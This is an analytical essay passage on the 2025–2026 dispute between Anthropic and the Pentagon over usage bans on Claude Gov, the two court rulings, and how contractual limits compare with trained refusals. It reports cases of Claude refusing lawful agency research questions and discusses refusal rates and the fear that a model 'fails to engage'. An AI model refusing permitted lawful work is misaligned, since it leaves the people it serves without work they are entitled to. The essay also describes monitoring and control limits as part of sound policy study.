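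Hepworth and colleagues support the idea with argument and a fictional scenario, but it could be tested fairly cheaply. A commander would write one paragraph of intent. Twenty officers and the machine would then face the same situations, all outside the plan, and the commander would mark their choices without knowing who made them. If the machine's marks were much worse than the officers', the army could keep it to missions with fixed limits. If they were similar, a military lawyer would then mark the same choices, in case the commander's own reading of the intent was the problem.

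## Who decides when the maker and the military disagree?

A commander can correct a machine that has misread an order but can't overrule a supplier whose contract forbids the mission. In an early dispute over military work, mostly between Google and its own staff, thousands of employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven. In June 2018 Google said it wouldn't renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons.

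Maven continued without Google. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge on weapons, and its executives argued that companies and democratic governments should work together on AI that supports national security. The pledge had lasted less than seven years, and nobody outside the company could have enforced it. Military customers can't rely on a supplier's policy either, since a company that accepts weapons work today may refuse it later.

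Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, reached two federal courts. One of them described in unusual detail how a supplier's values get into a military model.

### How Anthropic's values reached Claude Gov

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how Anthropic tries to control the use of its models. The commercial version of Claude has three kinds of protection, and Claude Gov has only some of them.

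One is training. Anthropic trains Claude to follow human values and intentions, partly with a written constitution that describes the character and priorities it wants the model to have. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and asks it to likewise refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. But the constitution covers Anthropic's models for the general public, and the company has said that some specialised models don't fully fit it. It has also said that Claude Gov refuses less often when working with classified material. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the constitution how Claude Gov would respond to a doubtful order.

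Anthropic also monitors the commercial version of Claude with software that can detect activity the company considers harmful and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a limited monitor that gives each prompt a risk score but can't block the prompt or change the answer. Anthropic can't see the scores.

Finally, the supplier's usage policy sets contractual terms on what its AI model may be used for. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon was looser than its public one, and by January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. But Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these bans, and it couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, so it might never have found out if an officer had used Claude Gov to help run an autonomous weapon.

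Lin also found that deployed Claude models are static, meaning they don't change by themselves. Once a model is running on a Pentagon system, Anthropic can't access it, alter it or shut it down. To change the model's behaviour, the company has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before it replaces the old one. A static model can still behave differently as its context grows, but the Pentagon's staff supply that context. Anthropic's values can therefore affect the model's answers only through training that has already happened.

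These findings rest on statements by two Anthropic executives. The government had good reason to contradict them but offered no evidence against them. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, had claimed in a memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. Government lawyers later dropped that claim and argued more narrowly that a future version might contain changes that are hard to detect. Research on fine-tuning gives this worry some support, because training can affect behaviour that testers don't think to check. But the same worry applies to every supplier's models, and the Pentagon decides when to install a new version.

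### "Any lawful use"

For about two years, the Pentagon worked with Anthropic under both bans without treating them as a security risk. It cleared the company for top secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The disagreement began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI models. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic removed most of them but kept the two bans.

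On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this demand general policy. In his AI strategy, he told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

The clause lets the Pentagon make all the choices that the law leaves open, though its wording sounds neutral. The law of war allows reasonable commanders to weigh civilian deaths differently, and American policy allows autonomous weapons that meet its requirements. Anthropic's bans would have taken a few of these choices away from the Pentagon, but they didn't limit how many civilians a lawful strike could kill.

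Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for the two bans. He said Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could do so much harm. He also worried that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Michael gave a less flattering account of the talks. He said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of the bans, which he described as a demand for a role in approving operations. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to restrict operational decisions except through its usage policy. An air defence crew with a minute to decide would have no time for such a call, though staff planning next month's operations might.

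Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and that no supplier would have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods for national defence. Lin pointed out that these threats were hard to reconcile, since Hegseth would be treating Anthropic as a danger to national security in one case and as essential to it in the other.

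Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. The next day, when the company received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on their draft contract.

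By then the United States was at war with Iran, and its forces were reportedly using Claude.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. The laws look similar, but their wording differs in ways that decided the cases:

| | Case in California | Case in Washington, DC |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10, enacted in 2011 | Section 4713 of Title 41, enacted in 2018 |
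| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest word for what they might do | "Subvert" | "Manipulate" |
| Result | Anthropic won on 27 August | The Pentagon won on 25 September |
| Was the Pentagon punishing Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No |

In California, Lin decided that Section 3252 concerns covert sabotage, and that a company doesn't become a saboteur by openly insisting on contract terms. An article in Lawfare traces the law to a case in which a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified Pentagon networks. Lin also found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal power to ban military contractors from all business with the company. Lin noted that by April, officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's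 newer model, Mythos, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

The Washington case went differently from the start. In April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court there, declined to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reports. The court thought leaving the Pentagon free to choose its AI suppliers during a war mattered more than a company's financial losses, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

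On 25 September a three-judge panel upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Katsas held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude, in the law's sense, by training it not to perform certain tasks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Under Section 4713, it didn't matter that the company had no hostile motive. He also accepted the Pentagon's preference for a complete exclusion, because checking each system that used Claude would have been slow, costly and uncertain.

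Katsas relied partly on two incidents described in Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). At one agency, Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas as calling Anthropic "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". He thought the Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage".

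Lin had considered what seem to be the same incidents and given them much less weight. In one, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with it to fix the problem. In the other, an Anthropic executive talking with a Pentagon software supplier had questioned a use of Claude. Michael didn't identify anything Anthropic did to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to it.

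The refusals at the health agency show that a supplier's training can interfere with lawful government work, but they are weak evidence about Claude Gov, which Anthropic built for different customers.

The rulings are compatible on what the two laws mean. Katsas accepted that Lin could reasonably find no hostile motive and that the law in her case was narrower than the one in his. The judges disagree about why the Pentagon acted. Lin cited the memo in which Michael wrote that the risk from Anthropic had grown partly because of its hostile conduct in the press. Katsas noted that the Pentagon had done nothing about Anthropic's years of public advocacy, and concluded that it had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

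Henderson would have limited "manipulate" to deceptive or subversive acts, like the sabotage mentioned beside it in the law. She warned that contractors would otherwise have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat. (The Clearinghouse summarizes her as arguing that Anthropic did fit the law's definition, which seems to be a mistake.) At the May hearing, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

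The National Law Review also raises her concern about how far the majority's reading could extend. An ordinary software company that can send updates, or cut off customers who don't pay, might also count as a supply chain risk. This seems to be a weakness in the ruling, because a definition that covers almost every software supplier doesn't help identify the dangerous ones.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's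 Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court doesn't seem to have ruled on the request by late November.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. But by mid-October, the Pentagon hadn't posted the formal order needed to apply the exclusion broadly, according to Steptoe.

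### Contract terms and trained refusals

The two courts also seem to disagree about the technology. Lin found that Anthropic couldn't enforce its usage policy by technical means, while Katsas said it could do so through training. Both can be right, because they were considering different stages. Anthropic can't alter a model the Pentagon is already running, but it could train the next one to refuse whatever the contract forbids.

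A contractual limit and a trained refusal affect a military user very differently:

| | Limit in a contract | Trained refusal |
|---|---|---|
| How the military finds it | By reading the contract | By testing the model, which may miss some refusals |
| What happens when an officer crosses it | The model answers as usual, and the supplier may sue or end the contract if it finds out | The model may refuse, or do only part of the task |
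| How to make an exception | The two sides agree on one | New instructions may help, but otherwise the supplier has to train a new model |
| What else it affects | Only what the wording covers, though people may dispute the wording | Possibly lawful requests that resemble the forbidden one |

Katsas's fear that a defence system will fail to engage is about trained refusals. A contractual limit might lead a commander to leave Claude out of a system months before a battle, but it can't stop the software from working during one. Lin treated Anthropic's two bans as contractual. There seems to be no public record of Claude Gov refusing an order during an operation. No one disputed Anthropic's claim that, apart from the argument over restrictions, government customers had only praised Claude's performance.

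The Pentagon could also measure how often a model refuses. Suppose testers send it 3,000 realistic, lawful requests and it refuses none. By the same rule of thumb as in the drone's trials, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the true refusal rate is below 0.1 per cent. A headquarters that sends 20,000 similar requests a day might still have up to 20 of them refused.

An analyst who gets a refusal can rephrase the question or do the work by hand. If an air defence system has two seconds to react, a single refusal could get people killed, but so could a lost connection or a nonsensical answer. Whatever the maker's values were, engineers who put a language model in such a system would need a backup, such as simpler software that takes over when the model doesn't respond.

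Removing refusals altogether also has a drawback. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 requests are unlawful, and that a model refuses 90 per cent of those and 0.5 per cent of the lawful ones. It then refuses nine unlawful requests and about 50 lawful ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of request could do. This is the same kind of choice as setting the drone's threshold, except that the supplier makes most of it during training. Soldiers have a duty to refuse plainly illegal orders, so a military whose software carried out every order would lose a check that it expects its soldiers to provide.

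### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. According to extracts that OpenAI published, the Pentagon may use its models for all lawful purposes. The agreement rules out using them to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI later announced additional wording against the deliberate surveillance of Americans. It also said its models would run only in the cloud, it would keep control of its safety software, and OpenAI staff with security clearances would be involved.

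Anthropic's limit on weapons would have stayed in place if Pentagon policy had changed, even though it seems to add little to existing rules. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which needn't mean human control of each attack, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive.

But OpenAI may have kept more practical power than Anthropic had. If its safety software can block requests, the company could affect a live operation, which Anthropic couldn't do with Claude Gov's monitor. By Katsas's reasoning, that would seem to make OpenAI at least as much of a supply chain risk as Anthropic.

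Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo, according to a news article in the court record. He was criticising a rival that had just gained the customer he was losing, so his opinion warrants some caution, as does OpenAI's description of its own contract. The full text of the contract would help settle the matter.

Less is public about Google and xAI. Google's Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil in December 2025. News reports in February 2026 said that xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work. Neither company seems to have published its contract. Hegseth's strategy requires the clause in every AI contract, so both have probably accepted it or will have to, but they may have negotiated other, undisclosed conditions.

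Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic, according to the Clearinghouse's record. So did a group of former heads of the armed services and retired senior officers, which suggests that not everyone with military experience sees the supplier's limits as a threat.

### The case for the military

In a democracy, elected leaders should decide how the country fights. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary or cut the budget. Nobody elected Amodei, and he himself said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. A company's values can also change with its management or its business, as Google's pledge shows. If five suppliers each had their own list of forbidden missions, a commander would have to know which program could help with which task, and this might change with each new contract.

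Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed a brief supporting the government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

Even an honest supplier can create this uncertainty, because people disagree about what "autonomous" means. Suppose Claude helped classify radar tracks for a Patriot battery, and the crew switched to automatic mode as missiles approached. The battery could then fire each interceptor without a further human decision, which sounds like the use Anthropic bans. But it would be defending a base against missiles, and the Pentagon exempts some defences of this kind from its highest level of review. Anthropic might well accept this,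 but the officer in charge shouldn't have to guess, and might avoid a useful tool because the contract was unclear.

A more general argument is that the military can't rely on something it doesn't understand. At the May hearing, Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government. That is a good reason to test every language model carefully but a poor reason to exclude only Anthropic, since the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other model of this kind.

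The worry that a model might refuse in the middle of an operation deserves more weight, because an army that discovers a limit while people are under fire can't negotiate or change suppliers. This justifies requiring a supplier to disclose everything it has trained a model to refuse, but not punishing it for a limit it disclosed in a contract years earlier.

### The case for the maker

A maker may know things about its model that the customer doesn't. Anthropic has seen how Claude behaves and fails across many kinds of work. Amodei told the Pentagon that the two bans came from that knowledge, not from doubts about the military's expertise. His warning about autonomous weapons was somewhat like a crane manufacturer's load limit. An army may decide to exceed the limit in an emergency, but it can't make the manufacturer say the crane is safe.

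The maker's knowledge has gaps too. The Pentagon tests Claude on realistic military tasks, and Anthropic doesn't supervise those tests or see the prompts officers enter afterwards. If good tests showed that a later model made fewer mistakes than a human crew at a narrow task, such as defending a ship from missiles, Anthropic would need a reason other than unreliability to refuse that use.

The maker might be entitled to refuse, because a company can decline work on moral grounds even if its product works perfectly. A printing firm that won't print a party's leaflets doesn't decide the election. The Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and Lawfare points out that the government doesn't need extraordinary powers to drop one. This argument is strongest when other suppliers are willing, as Hegseth said they were. If every capable company refused, together they would decide what the military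 could do.

The Pentagon couldn't have removed Claude everywhere just by cancelling its contract, because other contractors had built Claude into their own products. Lin thought that ordinary procurement rules already provided ways to deal with subcontractors, and that the Pentagon hadn't explained why those weren't enough.

The law may also lag behind what the technology can do. Suppose an agency legally buys location records, purchase histories and social media posts for a million Americans, and an analyst needs an hour to read each person's file. Reading them all would take 500 analysts about a year, so the agency will probably look only at people it has some reason to suspect. If software needs ten seconds per file, 100 copies could finish in about 28 hours. The agency could then examine everyone's records without any change in the law. Lawmakers who allowed it to buy the records may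 never have considered this.

Critics can fairly answer that Congress should fix the law, and that a private contract is a poor substitute. A contract covers only one supplier, and the agency can buy a similar model from another. But new laws can take years, and a company that thinks the gap in the law is dangerous doesn't have to help the agency exploit it in the meantime. This argument for refusing is weaker for autonomous weapons, because the law of war already applies to them and the main doubt is whether a weapon can comply with it.

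On balance, Anthropic seems entitled to refuse both uses, and the Pentagon to stop buying from it. Congress could set rules on both uses for every supplier, so that what is allowed no longer depends on which company wins the contract. Before the military installs a model, the supplier should list what it has deliberately trained the model to refuse, and testers should look for other refusals. The list would never be complete, because training a model to refuse one kind of request can affect how it responds to others, but a commander would at least know about the intended refusals.
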